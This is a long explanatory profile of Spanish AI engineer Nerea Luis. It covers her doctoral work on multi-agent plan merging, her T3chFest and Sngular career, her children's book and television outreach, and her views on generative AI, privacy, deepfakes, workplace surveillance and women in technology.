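# Nerea Luis on explaining artificial intelligence and its social impact in Spain

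## Who is Nerea Luis, and what experience does she speak from?

Nerea Luis Mingueza is a Spanish engineer who works in artificial intelligence (AI). She earned a doctorate in computer science at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M) and co-founded T3chFest, a technology festival on the university's Leganés campus. She then joined the Spanish technology company Sngular, where she came to lead the AI team, and later became an independent consultant. She also explains science and technology to the public, known in Spain as *divulgación*, on stage and on the television programme *Órbita Laika*.

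Nerea Luis's speaker page for EuroPython 2025, a programmers' conference, lists a talk on the boom in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. She did her doctoral research on a different, older kind of AI.

### Doctoral research on automated planning

In her doctoral thesis, *Plan Merging via Plan Reuse*, Luis Mingueza (2019) recalls arriving at a UC3M research group in 2012, asking to work with robots, and deciding on a doctorate at the end of 2014. Daniel Borrajo and Susana Fernández supervised the thesis, which is dated 20 May 2019. In 2016 she spent four months at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh with the roboticist Manuela Veloso, whose laboratory later worked with her on the robotics chapter. The thesis's central algorithm first appeared in a 2014 workshop paper, and Luis, Fernández and Borrajo (2019) published the full account in a journal article,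 *Plan merging by reuse for multi-agent planning*.

Her field was automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The thesis introduces it with the example of ordering a pizza by phone, which takes a few steps in the right order: open the app, customise the pizza, choose how to pay and confirm. The restaurant's work is harder to plan because one team makes the dough, another adds the toppings and a third delivers, and their plans have to fit together. Researchers call this multi-agent planning, and it also arises in warehouses full of robots, school bus routes and drone surveillance.

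A planning program needs two descriptions in a formal language. The "domain" lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The "problem" gives the starting state and the goals. The program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goals. With many agents and many goals, the number of possible sequences grows very rapidly, and a single program that plans for all the agents at once slows down badly. Agents could exchange messages while they plan, but that also takes time. Luis's idea was to let every agent plan as if it were alone and then repair the clashes between their plans.

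Her algorithm, PMR (Plan Merging by Reuse), is easiest to follow in the thesis's own example of three trucks and four packages:

1. PMR divides the deliveries among the trucks. Truck 1, in city B, gets one package for city A. Truck 2, in A, gets two packages for B. Truck 3, also in A, gets one for C.
2. A planner works out a separate plan for each truck: load, drive, unload.
3. PMR strings the three plans together into one list of eleven actions.
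4. A separate program, the validator, goes through the list and checks that the conditions for each action hold when its turn comes. Here they do.
5. PMR rearranges the list so that the trucks work at the same time. The eleven actions now fit into four time steps.

Now suppose that trucks need drivers and that each city has only one. Trucks 2 and 3 both start in A, and their plans use the same driver because nobody coordinated them. In the combined list, truck 2 leaves for B with the driver, so she is gone when truck 3 needs her. The validator rejects the list, and PMR passes it to a second planner, which looks for a working plan that reuses actions from the broken one. For instance, it could put truck 1's driver, who has just arrived from B, into truck 3 and leave all the loading and unloading unchanged. PMR starts from scratch and plans for all the trucks together only if none of them can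 find a plan on its own.

Repair of this kind works well when the correct plan resembles the broken one, which isn't always the case. The thesis gives the example of a space rover that must collect soil and rock samples. If a direct path to the samples is added to its map, a program that reuses the old plan will still send the rover the long way round. Luis therefore wrote her own repair planner, RRPT-Plan, which mixes reuse with fresh search. In the first round, it copies actions from the old plan for as long as they still apply. In each later round, it chooses at random between copying more actions, searching straight towards the goal, and taking a detour through a randomly chosen state, with probabilities set by the user.

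The results were mixed. Luis Mingueza writes in her conclusions that PMR's strengths did not show on the test problems of a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners. They appeared on larger problems in which many agents rarely got in each other's way, where the finished plans needed notably few time steps. In the robotics chapter, teams of simulated robots had to cover a floor plan without colliding, in fourteen scenarios. A version of PMR that spread the work evenly solved six of them before time ran out, and a rival planner, SIW, solved ten. Luis then noticed that her description of how a robot moves unnecessarily required its destination to be free, even at the stage when each robot planned alone. She deleted this condition and ran the tests again. PMR now solved twelve scenarios and SIW eleven, though SIW's plans were still shorter in several of them. Luis concedes in the thesis that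 plan reuse copes when a clash affects a couple of actions but is not enough when the robots must change much more.

A chatbot has no such line for engineers to delete. CATEDU (2026), a Spanish teacher-training text, defines generative AI as systems that create new content, such as images, music or text, after learning patterns from large collections of data. Those collections are called training data. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the system's output resembles the examples, without anyone writing rules for which word may follow another.

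Planners and generative systems have nearly opposite strengths. A planner can do only what its domain description covers, so PMR could not write a poem about trucks. But a validator can check its plans completely, action by action. A generative system will attempt almost any request, though its answer may read well and be false. Checking that answer requires an outside standard, which exists for computer code or a formal proof but often not for a paragraph of advice.

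Luis was familiar with this contrast well before chatbots became popular. In her thesis, she sorts artificial agents into those that follow if-then rules, those that reason from a model of the world and those that learn, and she places planning in the middle group. She notes that the ability of learning agents depends on the quality of the information they process. She also tried learning methods herself, in a 2018 conference poster on the video game StarCraft. Her doctorate is evidence that she can design an AI system, test it against rivals and report where it fails, but not that she has done research on language models.

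### T3chFest

Luis started the festival before she started the doctorate. Palacios Alonso (2022) writes in *Master Class by Nerea Luis Mingueza*, a notice from another Madrid university, that Luis co-founded it in 2013. UC3M (2024) describes it as a non-profit event run by student and alumni volunteers with the university's support. Students get in free, and industry professionals also attend. The 2024 edition had about 70 talks over two days in March, some for beginners and some that assumed a technical background.

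Anyone can propose a talk at T3chFest. According to its *Call for Talks*, the organisers evaluate the proposals themselves and do not require speaking experience. In her thesis, Luis thanks her fellow organisers for the Christmases they spent voting on talks. For 2024 the organisers chose 60 people out of 749 applicants, or about one in twelve, as UC3M's *Alicia Pose Díez de la Lastra at T3chFest 2024* reports.

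Sources differ on how many people attend T3chFest. In *The Generation that Finished Learning Analogically but Started Doing Business Digitally*, an essay mostly about leadership, Luis (2020) gives more than 2,000 attendees and 90 speakers a year. A page that T3chFest prepared for sponsors of the 2024 edition gives a lower figure of over 1,600 people in person, plus more than 12,000 views of the live stream. For 2025, the business directory Motherbase reproduces the festival's own description, which again gives "more than 2000 attendees". That is a round number from promotional text, and the figure on the sponsors' page looks more like a count. Nerdearla (2026), a report by visiting organisers of an Argentine technology conference, confirms that the 2026 edition ran for two days with four talks at a time, but gives no attendance figure.

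Luis helped to found T3chFest and was still choosing its talks when she finished her thesis. Her role in the festival today is unclear. Nerdearla credits Mario Montes with organising it for more than ten years and does not mention her, so it would be wrong to say that she runs it.

### Sngular, consulting and Lumi Labs

Luis left the university soon after her thesis. In her essay of November 2020, she wrote that she had been in industry for "just over a year" and was a data engineer at Sngular. By May 2021 she was an AI engineer there, and she gave the opening talk in a series of public lectures for the research institute DaSCI. DaSCI's *Artificial Intelligence for all audiences* (2021) takes its title from that talk. A year later, according to Palacios Alonso, she was leading projects in machine learning, computer vision (software that interprets images) and responsible AI. She later directed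 the company's AI team. According to EuroPython, she had also led projects in natural language processing (software that handles human language).

This part of her career is the closest to the generative systems she now explains, since both fields had come to rely on models that learn from data. It is also the hardest for an outsider to assess, because the biographies from her Sngular years and after name fields of work but no client, product or result, whereas the thesis sets out every algorithm and every failed test.

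By 2025 she had left Sngular. EuroPython describes her as an independent AI consultant and advisor and a co-founder of Lumi Labs. *Nerea Luis Mingueza*, a speaker page from the Barcelona start-up fair 4YFN, lists the same two roles and adds that she teaches and gives training at technical and business schools. Neither page explains what Lumi Labs does, so her role there is little evidence of her expertise.

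Most of her recognition came during her doctorate. Google gave her a Women Techmakers scholarship in 2016, and in 2018 the Cotec Foundation, which promotes innovation in Spain, chose her as an expert on technology, talent and gender. In 2019 the Spanish Royal House awarded her the Order of Civil Merit, a state decoration.

Also in 2018, Ciencia en el Parlamento, an initiative that brings scientific evidence to Spanish legislators, selected her to present such evidence in Congress. She was therefore explaining research to legislators before she worked as a consultant.

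Luis now sells AI advice and training, and she also explains AI to the public. A consultant gains when organisations conclude that AI is useful and that they need help with it. This is a reason to take more care when she recommends that companies or schools adopt AI or train people to use it, but not to dismiss her explanations of how a system works, which others can check.

Luis's recent subjects include schools. The Spanish education newspaper Magisnet published an interview with her on 14 September 2026, titled *La IA personaliza el aprendizaje, pero no reemplaza el trato humano*. The headline comes from her and means "AI personalises learning but does not replace human contact". The newspaper's summary introduces her as a doctor of computer science and AI specialist who favours using the technology's benefits critically, and it doesn't mention a company.

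## How does she explain AI to people without technical training?

Luis likes to start from a task that her readers already know. In her thesis it was ordering a pizza, and in her children's book, *Mi primer libro sobre inteligencia artificial* ("My first book about artificial intelligence"; Luis Mingueza, 2025), it is cooking and tidying up. She greets the reader with "¡Hola, mundo!" ("Hello, world!"), the message that a beginner's first program traditionally puts on the screen. The Spanish publisher Anaya published the book in January 2025, with illustrations by Ignacio Hernández.

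In her introduction, she says she will cover programming first, then robots, then AI, which she describes as a field in which machines learn from us and help us make decisions. Before explaining AI, she discusses programs that don't learn.

### The recipe and the robot

Programming, Luis tells her readers, is like writing a recipe that tells a computer exactly what to do. Her example is a robot that has to put toys away in a box. It needs instructions step by step, and she calls these instructions "programming code". She leaves the steps to the reader's imagination, but they might go like this:

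1. Look for a toy on the floor.
2. If there isn't one, stop.
3. Go to the toy and pick it up.
4. Carry it to the box and drop it in.
5. Go back to step 1.

A child who tries to write this list will learn a lot about programming. The order matters, because a robot can't drop a toy that it hasn't picked up. Step 5 saves the programmer from writing the same lines for every toy. Without step 2, the robot would keep searching even when no toys were left on the floor.

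"Exactly" is the important word in Luis's comparison. Cookery books often give instructions such as "add a little salt", which a cook interprets from experience. A computer has no such experience, so "Go to the toy" would have to become a series of much smaller instructions about wheels, distances and obstacles.

Seventeen unexplained pairs of characters, beginning with 72 65 63, appear beside the example. They are numbers in base sixteen, a notation programmers often use, and each one represents a letter or a space. The first, 72, equals 7 × 16 + 2, or 114, the standard computer code for a lowercase "r". Together they spell "recoge el juguete", or "pick up the toy".

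It's a nice puzzle for an older child, and it correctly shows that computers store words as numbers. But the hidden message is only an order in Spanish, so a robot with those seventeen numbers in its memory wouldn't move until somebody wrote the program for finding and lifting a toy.

### Where the recipe stops working

The first step in the list is the hardest, because the robot has to tell a toy from a slipper. A programmer could write rules for this, but each new rule would bring new exceptions. If the rules said that toys are small and brightly coloured, the robot would pick up an orange and leave a grey cloth rabbit on the floor.

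Engineers now usually solve this kind of problem by training a system on examples, as they do with generative AI. They collect thousands of photographs, label each one "toy" or "not a toy", and let a training program adjust the system's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. The system can then classify new photographs.

People still write a recipe, the training program, but it explains how to adjust the numbers and contains nothing about what toys look like. The closest kitchen comparison is a cook who has never read a recipe but has tasted thousands of soups and been told which ones were good.

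The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Luis could help her simulated robots by deleting one unnecessary condition. But if this robot puts slippers in the box, there may be no faulty instruction to find, and the engineers might need more photographs of slippers and another round of training. If they photographed only plastic toys, the robot may ignore the cloth rabbit even if they wrote the rest of the program carefully.

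Luis's phrase about machines that learn from us describes modern AI better than the recipe does, because it refers to the people who supply the examples. But the word "learn" could easily mislead a young reader into thinking that machines learn the way children do. A small child may need to see only a couple of teddy bears to recognise the next one, and can ask what it's for.

Starting with the recipe is still sensible, because readers can more easily see what is odd about a system without written steps after meeting one that has them. But they may remember only the recipe and assume that somebody at a technology company wrote each of a chatbot's answers in advance, a mistake adults also make.

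Luis uses the same approach for the Internet, which she compares to a large spider's web connecting computers and phones around the world. She explains that a device communicates with others whenever someone sends a message or searches for something, then moves on to refrigerators, washing machines and lights that people control from a phone. Unlike a spider's web, the Internet has no centre, but the comparison does show why a message can reach a stranger's phone on another continent.

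She also tells children that programming is no longer just for scientists and engineers, and that anyone can learn it. She recommends Scratch, a free tool in which children build games and animations out of coloured blocks, without complicated mathematics. In a first book, this encouragement may be more useful than the explanation.

### A talk for specialists and everyone else

Luis opened the Ada Lovelace lecture series on 31 May 2021 with a talk called "Artificial Intelligence for all audiences". The institute DaSCI and the University of Granada organised the series with other universities. According to the University of Granada's *Comienza el ciclo Ada Lovelace, sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the purpose was to bring AI closer to both specialist and general audiences. DaSCI promised AI for everyone "without prejudice and with knowledge as a flag".

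A mixed audience is difficult because a comparison that helps one listener can irritate another. Luis had to introduce the whole field, while later speakers in the series had narrower subjects. DaSCI's *Ada Lovelace Talks* lists a lecture on COVID-19 and data science for that September and one called "An orchestra of neurons" for November.

OpenAI released ChatGPT eighteen months later, so Luis was explaining AI to the public before most people had typed a question to a chatbot. By 2025 that had changed. Her talk to programmers at EuroPython that year was called "The Boom of Generative AI: realities, promises and awkward situations", a title for an audience that had already heard the promises.

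### Television and radio

Luis has reached a wider public through *Órbita Laika*, a programme of humour, interviews and experiments that the public broadcaster RTVE has shown since 2014. The mathematician Eduardo Sáenz de Cabezón presents it, and specialists handle the separate sections. In the tenth season, the researcher Elisabet Prats talked about chemistry every week, according to IMB-CNM's *Researcher Elisabet Prats heads the Chemistry section* (2024). That season's episodes covered the science of counterfeiting, amusement parks and the Titanic.

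EuroPython says Luis had the new technology section of a national television programme for several seasons, but it does not say how many seasons or which topics she covered. This is good evidence that the programme trusted her to explain technology, but much weaker evidence of how she explains it. The book is a better source for that.

The show's format probably limits what any contributor can explain. According to *Combatir las pseudociencias es una obligación de la televisión pública*, a 2015 Universidad Complutense de Madrid interview with the director José Antonio Pérez, the team was rehearsing and recording two programmes in a single day. That routine may have changed since. But the programme lasts about an hour and includes experiments and jokes, so a contributor has only minutes for a subject that gets a whole lecture at a university.

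EuroPython also names her as a contributor to *Cuerpos Especiales*, a comedy programme on the music station Europa FM. Many of its listeners probably tune in for the jokes. She can't use pictures or props on radio, so listeners have to understand a comparison like the recipe from words alone.

### Does *Órbita Laika* reach young people?

Prieto-Arosa, Castellanos-Pineda and Túñez-López (2026), in *Comunicación científica para jóvenes*, studied the digital strategy of the television programme *Órbita Laika* and concluded that the programme mostly wasn't connecting with people born between 1995 and 2010. They didn't study Luis, and none of the ten Instagram posts they list mentions her.

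The researchers analysed two episodes from late 2023, those ten posts, and 40 TikTok videos with the programme's hashtag. They also showed a preview of the episodes to nine final-year journalism students in Santiago de Compostela, six women and three men aged 21 or 22. The students discussed the preview in an online meeting in May 2024, then each designed something new for the programme.

The programme had no TikTok account of its own. Of the 40 videos, 24 came from La 2, nine from the contributor Moure Ortega and seven from RTVE, whose latest was from 2021. Most of the broadcasters' videos were clips from the television show, and the researchers found many of them too long or hard to follow out of context.

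The most popular Instagram clip explained how to tell whether a yogurt is healthy. It got 9,585 likes, more than the other nine posts combined. A clip on why fruit ripens came second with 1,881. Prieto-Arosa and colleagues take this as a sign that viewers respond to science from everyday life, and the students agreed. This would support Luis's habit of starting from kitchens and toy boxes. However, the yogurt clip featured Boticaria García, a pharmacist well known online, and her followers may account for many of the likes.

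Between 18 April and 16 May 2024, the Instagram account had an interaction rate of 0% and was losing followers, and the researchers describe it as a "ghost" presence. The 0% rate is not very informative, because the season had ended in December and the last post they list is from 12 April, six days before the measurement began. With no new posts, there was little for followers to react to. The researchers suggest that the end of the season may explain the result.

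The researchers' second look, in July 2025, is more convincing because it covers a season when the show was on air. The account had published 465 new posts, nearly all of them clips from the programme. The clips kept the wide shape of a television screen, which looks small on a phone held upright. Only 19 videos were upright, and the posts stopped when the season ended. They found nothing new from the three accounts on TikTok.

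The nine journalism students summed up RTVE's attitude to young viewers as "I can, but I don't want to". They disliked the late hour and found the playful sections unclear, even when the presenter was in costume. They all came from one university and know more about media than most people their age, so they don't represent their generation. But some of their suggestions resemble what Luis does. They proposed short videos for children on topics such as the uses of AI, and they wanted doctoral students on the programme as a bridge between technical and ordinary language. Luis was still a doctoral student when she explained research to legislators.

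The study gives good reason to think that RTVE was wasting material on young people's phones, but it has no television ratings. It also has no test of what viewers learned, so it can't show whether they understood technology better after watching a section on it, Luis's or anyone else's.

### AI in schools

The headline of Luis's September 2026 interview with Magisnet is that AI personalises learning but does not replace human contact. These two claims need different evidence.

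A chatbot can explain fractions again, more slowly, to the one child in the class who didn't follow. There is some evidence that this can help the child learn. In its course for teachers, CATEDU reports that recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that generative AI had a combined effect of g = 0.68 on learning. Here, g is the difference between two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations, which show how widely results are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an average pupil in the AI group would do better than about 75% of the pupils in the comparison group.

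That is a large effect for education, but CATEDU stresses that the benefit is uneven and depends on the conditions. The figure also covers generative AI in general, not AI tutors specifically.

For comparison, CATEDU cites the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who found that pupils with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above the average of an ordinary class. On the same bell curve, the average tutored pupil would beat about 98% of that class. Schools can't afford a tutor for every child, and engineers have tried for decades to make software do part of the job. The pooled effect of generative AI is about a third of Bloom's, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of study.

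These numbers don't settle Luis's second claim, because test scores don't measure whether a teacher noticed that a pupil had stopped eating lunch with the others. To find out whether human contact also matters for learning, researchers would have to give two groups the same AI tool, with close attention from a teacher in only one group, and compare the results. Her claim could also be a judgement about what schools ought to protect, which no experiment could refute.

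The distinction matters in practice because of money. An AI system can help a pupil who would never have had a private tutor without replacing anyone. But a school short of funds could use the same system to justify employing fewer teachers, even if the pupils lost something by it. Luis's headline is easy to agree with in the first case. In the second, the school would have to decide how much it is willing to pay for the human contact she wants to keep.

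## What does she say AI can do, and which risks does she name?

Luis gave her widest-ranging answers on AI's abilities and risks in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA* ("Challenges and opportunities of AI"), Sales asked Luis and five other Spanish specialists where AI stood and what would come next, which ethical challenges it raised, and how it affected people's privacy and data. The feature appeared in issue 123 of *Telos*, a magazine of the Fundación Telefónica. *Telos* lists Luis as a member of its scientific committee, and she sat on the panel that presented the issue on 30 November.

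Her answers run to about 300 words and focus on products people could already use, so they are fairly easy to check three years later.

### Office tools and simpler prompts

Luis said that companies were building AI into office software, email, video calls and graphic design programs, and that people would quickly learn to use it for everyday tasks. She was mostly describing what was already happening, since Microsoft began selling its Copilot assistant to large companies that same month. In January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its home subscriptions and Google included its Gemini models in its standard business subscriptions. Luis was right that AI would reach people through programs they already had, but its presence in those programs doesn't show that people have learned to use it well.

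She also expected models to adapt their tone and style to documents the user had already written, which she said would be key to simplifying prompts, the instructions that people type. For example, a letting agent chasing a late payment in 2023 might have had to ask for a polite but firm email in short sentences, without exclamation marks and signed with her first name. If the system already has fifty of the agent's emails, "remind flat 3B about the rent" should be enough.

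Engineers could do this by training the model further on her emails, which would change its internal numbers. It is cheaper to leave the model unchanged and have the program add some of her emails to the prompt without her seeing it. OpenAI began testing a memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to past conversations in April 2025. A month later, Google announced Gmail replies that draw on the user's earlier messages and files to match their tone.

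So Luis was right about the direction. Prompts have become simpler for some jobs, such as writing a short email, but programmers who give AI long tasks often write whole files of standing instructions in advance, which lets them type less each time.

### Gaussian splatting

Luis's most specialised expectation concerned Gaussian splatting, a technique for turning ordinary photographs into a three-dimensional scene. Researchers had presented it only that summer. It works roughly like this:

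1. Someone photographs a courtyard from many angles, and software works out where the camera stood each time.
2. The program fills the space with fuzzy coloured blobs. Each has a position, a shape, a colour and an opacity that fades from the centre along a bell curve, or Gaussian.
3. It flattens, or "splats", the blobs into a picture from one of the camera positions and compares the result with the real photograph.
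4. It adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, splits some, deletes others, and repeats this thousands of times.

To colour a pixel, the program blends the blobs from front to back. If a red blob with an opacity of 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with an opacity of 0.5, the pixel takes 60% of its colour from the red blob, 20% from the blue one (half of the remaining 40%), and the last 20% from whatever lies behind. These sums are quick, so a viewer can move through the courtyard on screen in real time and see it from places where nobody took a photograph.

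Luis mentioned splatting under image generation, but the original version adds very little new content. It reconstructs one scene from photographs of it and doesn't need a huge collection of examples. The distinction has since become less clear. Marble, which the company World Labs released in November 2025, generates a scene from a sentence or a single picture and can export it as Gaussian blobs. Luis called splatting one of the next trends. In 2024 people could make these scenes on a phone with the app Scaniverse, and splatting did become a trend among people who work with 3D images, though few others would recognise the name.

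### Training data and Adobe Firefly

When asked about ethics, Luis first discussed how developers collect data for "foundation" models, which they train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. She saw progress in Adobe Firefly, an image generator that she said was trained only on "imágenes libres", or free images. But she said developers still had many open questions about how to ask permission and report their sources.

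The word "free" overstated the case. Adobe said it had trained Firefly on openly licensed work, work whose copyright had expired, and pictures from Adobe Stock, its own library, through which photographers sell their work. Many of them had uploaded their pictures before Firefly existed, under general terms that Adobe took to cover AI training. Adobe had a licence and later paid contributors a bonus, but it didn't ask each of them for permission.

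In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images came from AI generators, including Adobe's competitor Midjourney. Users had made the images and uploaded them to Adobe Stock. Adobe replied that it checks all stock images before accepting them. But Midjourney had been trained on pictures collected across the web without asking the artists, so the work of an illustrator who had never sold anything to Adobe could have influenced Firefly through someone else's Midjourney picture.

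Luis couldn't have known this from Adobe's public description in 2023. Her example is still a useful warning, because a company can hold a licence for every file in a collection without knowing whose work went into each one.

European law now covers part of what she raised. Since August 2025, developers who release a new general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the content they trained it on. Under the European Commission's template, they name large public datasets and the websites from which they took the most material. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law.

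This answers Luis's question about reporting, at least in outline, though an illustrator still can't look up a particular drawing in the summary. On permission, EU copyright law generally lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. This puts most of the work on the artist, and many people would not call it consent.

### Authorship and deepfakes

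Luis then raised the question of who owns AI-generated texts and images. She connected it with the need to claim authorship and to complain when somebody uses AI to make disinformation or deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings that pass for real ones.

These need different laws. Spain's Intellectual Property Law defines an author as the natural person who creates a work. Someone who types "a lighthouse in a storm" therefore has a weak claim to the picture, while an artist who reworks it heavily can claim their own contribution. But if the picture shows a real woman doing something she never did, copyright ownership hardly matters to her. She needs privacy, data protection or image rights law, or criminal law.

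In September 2023, two months before the *Telos* feature, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of local girls. In 2024, without needing a new law on deepfakes, a youth court sentenced fifteen minors to a year's probation for producing child-abuse images and for offences against moral integrity.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations and professionals who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for obviously artistic or satirical work. The Act also requires the makers of generative systems to mark their output so that other software can detect it. Neither rule would have helped much in Almendralejo, because the duty to disclose doesn't cover people acting privately, and a labelled fake nude still humiliates the girl it shows. In January 2026, the Spanish government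 approved a draft law that deals explicitly with AI imitations of a person's image or voice.

*The Metamorphosis of Truth*, a Spanish review of research on deepfakes, concludes that addressing them requires technology, legislation and education. In her own answer, Luis names the problem but doesn't propose a solution.

### What happens to an uploaded file

She said in the feature that many websites had started using generative AI to make images, answer questions about a PDF or summarise meetings. She advised people to understand the privacy risk before using one by finding out whether the company uses what they upload to retrain its model or only keeps it online for a while to answer them.

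Users of the large chatbots can find out in a few minutes whether their conversations are used for training. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switches this off in the settings, but by default it doesn't train on those of business customers. Luis noticed the same split in 2023, when she said that licences and cloud services that respect privacy were gradually appearing.

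The answer can change, though. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not normally train its Claude models on consumers' conversations. That month it announced that it would ask users for permission to do so, with the switch in its notice already set to "on". It also said that if users agreed, it would keep their conversations for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. Anyone who had followed Luis's advice in the spring would have needed to do so again in the autumn.

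A company may also keep data that it never uses for training. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers were suing it over copyright. The order lasted until September, and switching off training did not exempt users from it.

Luis speaks of the risk "we" expose ourselves to, but someone who uploads a recording of a meeting also exposes everyone else who spoke. Her advice is also in tension with her hopes for personalisation, because a system can imitate the letting agent's emails only if the agent lets it read them, including her tenants' names and debts.

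Other specialists in the feature were less worried about privacy. Óscar Corcho, a professor of AI in Madrid, doubted that AI had made the problem worse. The journalist and researcher Idoia Salazar thought compliance with European data protection law should in principle resolve it, apart from cases such as recommendation systems. Luis's answer is more useful to someone who wants to upload a file, because they can't easily tell whether a company complies.

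### Surveillance at work

A year later, Luis turned from what people choose to upload to what employers collect about them. Luis Mingueza (2024), in *La inteligencia artificial y los sistemas de vigilancia*, discusses wearable sensors, location tracking, cameras with facial recognition, and software that records the keyboards and screens of people working from home. DigitalES, a Spanish association of technology companies, published the essay that November. (Its byline describes her as a doctor of quantum computing, which is a mistake.)

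She accepts that monitoring can prevent accidents and raise productivity, but she worries that it can also make a workplace oppressive, and that companies may use opaque and biased systems to hire, assess or dismiss people. She wants companies to explain in plain terms how their automated decisions work, have the systems audited and train their staff. She writes that workers have a right to know which AI tools an employer uses, what data it collects and why.

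Spanish workers already had part of this. Since 2021, companies have had to tell works councils about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to a job, a requirement the essay doesn't mention. Workers who know about surveillance may also be unable to refuse it, such as a warehouse worker who understands that a wristband times her breaks but can't take it off.

Luis also recommends ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it should be better at protecting employees' data from hackers. But the company could securely store every keystroke its employees make without having a good reason to record them, and a security audit wouldn't reveal whether its hiring software was unfair to women.

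The essay is weakest on the law. Luis calls the AI Act a proposal, although it had entered into force on 1 August 2024. She lists both facial recognition and software that infers emotions from people's faces as prohibited uses. Since February 2025, the Act has barred employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but it contains no general ban on facial recognition at work. Her objection that emotion recognition is inaccurate and invites bad decisions fits the ban well.

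Her focus on employers has held up better. According to *Síntesis práctica del Reglamento de Inteligencia artificial* (2025), a Spanish legal summary, the Act covers those who use AI systems as well as those who create them. A company that uses AI therefore can't leave compliance entirely to its software supplier.

The most speculative section is about "neurorights", proposed protections for mental privacy and free will. Luis imagines employers using brain-computer interfaces to measure concentration or tiredness, and notes that Chile has begun to legislate. She cites infinite scroll, the design that keeps adding posts to the bottom of a page, as evidence that technology can reach into our minds. This design shows that an app can influence behaviour, but not that it can read thoughts.

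She writes only briefly about the future of work in general, saying that AI is not a passing trend and will redefine the nature of work in the coming decades. She gives no estimate of how many jobs it will create or destroy.

### Hype and anxiety in 2025

Luis returned to the subject of work on 18 July 2025, in a 45-minute keynote for programmers. In her abstract, in EuroPython's *The Boom of Generative AI* (2025), she jokes that data scientists were living peacefully until ChatGPT arrived. She then asks what is "truly applicable and transformative" about generative AI, and promises to look at how companies are adopting it or considering it.

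An abstract describes a talk in advance, so it is better evidence of her concerns than of her conclusions. She wanted to reduce the hype while also making people aware of "the transformation that is coming" and relieving some of their "technological anxiety". These aims are compatible if people are anxious because they have heard exaggerated claims, but less so if a programmer is anxious because the claims about programming are true.

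By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Luis was right to tell programmers that AI would noticeably affect their daily lives. Whether they should also feel calmer depends largely on whether employers use the time saved to build more software or to hire fewer people.

### Which tasks to leave to machines

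Five years earlier, in November 2020, Luis ended her essay on leadership by saying that people have to work out which tasks to hand over to machines and which to keep, and then work with the machines. She associated human inference and interpretation with creating, having ideas and investigating, and thought AI could improve the results.

Under this division in 2020, a program might search through ten thousand customer complaints, and an analyst would decide what they meant. Now an agent can search the complaints, suggest a cause, find the fault in the company's website, write a fix and test it, so investigating and having ideas are no longer clearly human tasks.

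People still make decisions, but now about how much to delegate and what to check. The company might let the agent read the complaints and change a copy of the website, but require a person's approval before customers see the new version. Rodríguez López describes a similar shift in *Capacidades para la era de la IA agéntica*, an article in the journal of Spain's data protection agency. When agents plan, decide and carry out whole workflows, the harder question is which skills people need to delegate and supervise without losing their own judgement.

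Luis's doctoral work helps explain why supervision is difficult. Her validator checked plans against a written list of possible actions and their conditions, but nobody has such a list for a whole company. Tests will catch some of the agent's mistakes, and a person has to look for the rest. If the agent finishes a day's work in an hour, the person who must read it all may become the slowest part of the process and be tempted to approve it unread.

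So the 2020 remark still holds as a principle, but it gives little guidance on where to draw the line. Luis made it at the end of an essay on another subject, where she could hardly be expected to settle the matter.

### General AI and the call for a pause

In the *Telos* feature, Luis's views contrast most sharply with those of Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of Spanish AI research at the national research council, CSIC. He saw no path from generative AI to a general AI that truly understands the world. He also thought generative AI was practically useless for science, and said he was more pessimistic than optimistic for the first time in his life.

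López de Mántaras names more harms than Luis does. Both mention deepfakes, but he feared that courts would one day have to reject a video of a crime because nobody could tell whether it was real, and that fakes would damage democracy. He also described workers in countries such as the Philippines and Pakistan who clean up the output of language models for about €0.50 an hour. Luis tells users how to protect themselves, but checking privacy settings doesn't affect those workers' wages, which is why López de Mántaras wanted civil society to organise.

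His judgement on science now looks wrong, because generative models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. He also said that pretrained systems were not becoming more general, which is hard to maintain now that one model can write software, work on proofs and interpret images. Someone who shares his view can still reply that solving a problem is different from understanding it. Luis's forecasts have been more accurate, partly because they were safer. She predicted how people would use existing products and did not address how far the technology could go.

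That question was already prominent. In March 2023 Elon Musk and more than a thousand others, citing risks to society and humanity, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial*. Sales did not ask her six specialists about the letter, and López de Mántaras brought up general AI unprompted. In the sources consulted, Luis does not comment on the pause, general AI or losing control of AI systems.

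## What does she say about women in technology and about bias?

In November 2020, Luis wrote an essay for *UNO*, a magazine from the communications consultancy LLYC, which had included her in a ranking of "future leaders" that year. She told readers that they would probably struggle to picture her as a typical leader because she was a woman who worked in technology, and she argued for a wider idea of who can lead.

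Luis wrote that people tend to imagine a leader as someone in a suit and tie, or as a successful founder under 30 who dropped out of education in Silicon Valley. She defines a leader in terms that don't favour men, as someone who brings out what each member of a team can do and combines their skills, without egos.

Luis cites her own career as evidence. She says that exceptional things happened to her over the previous eight years thanks to mentoring, mostly by women in technology and universities. She adds that role models a woman sees herself in eventually help her see herself as a leader, which took Luis about ten years.

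However, a mentor might read a student's draft or tell her which grant to apply for, while a role model may not know her. Luis's experience is better evidence for mentoring than for role models. It also provides little evidence of how girls first choose technology, because she had built a website with its own community at secondary school, before those eight years began. She credits the Internet for her own choice of technology.

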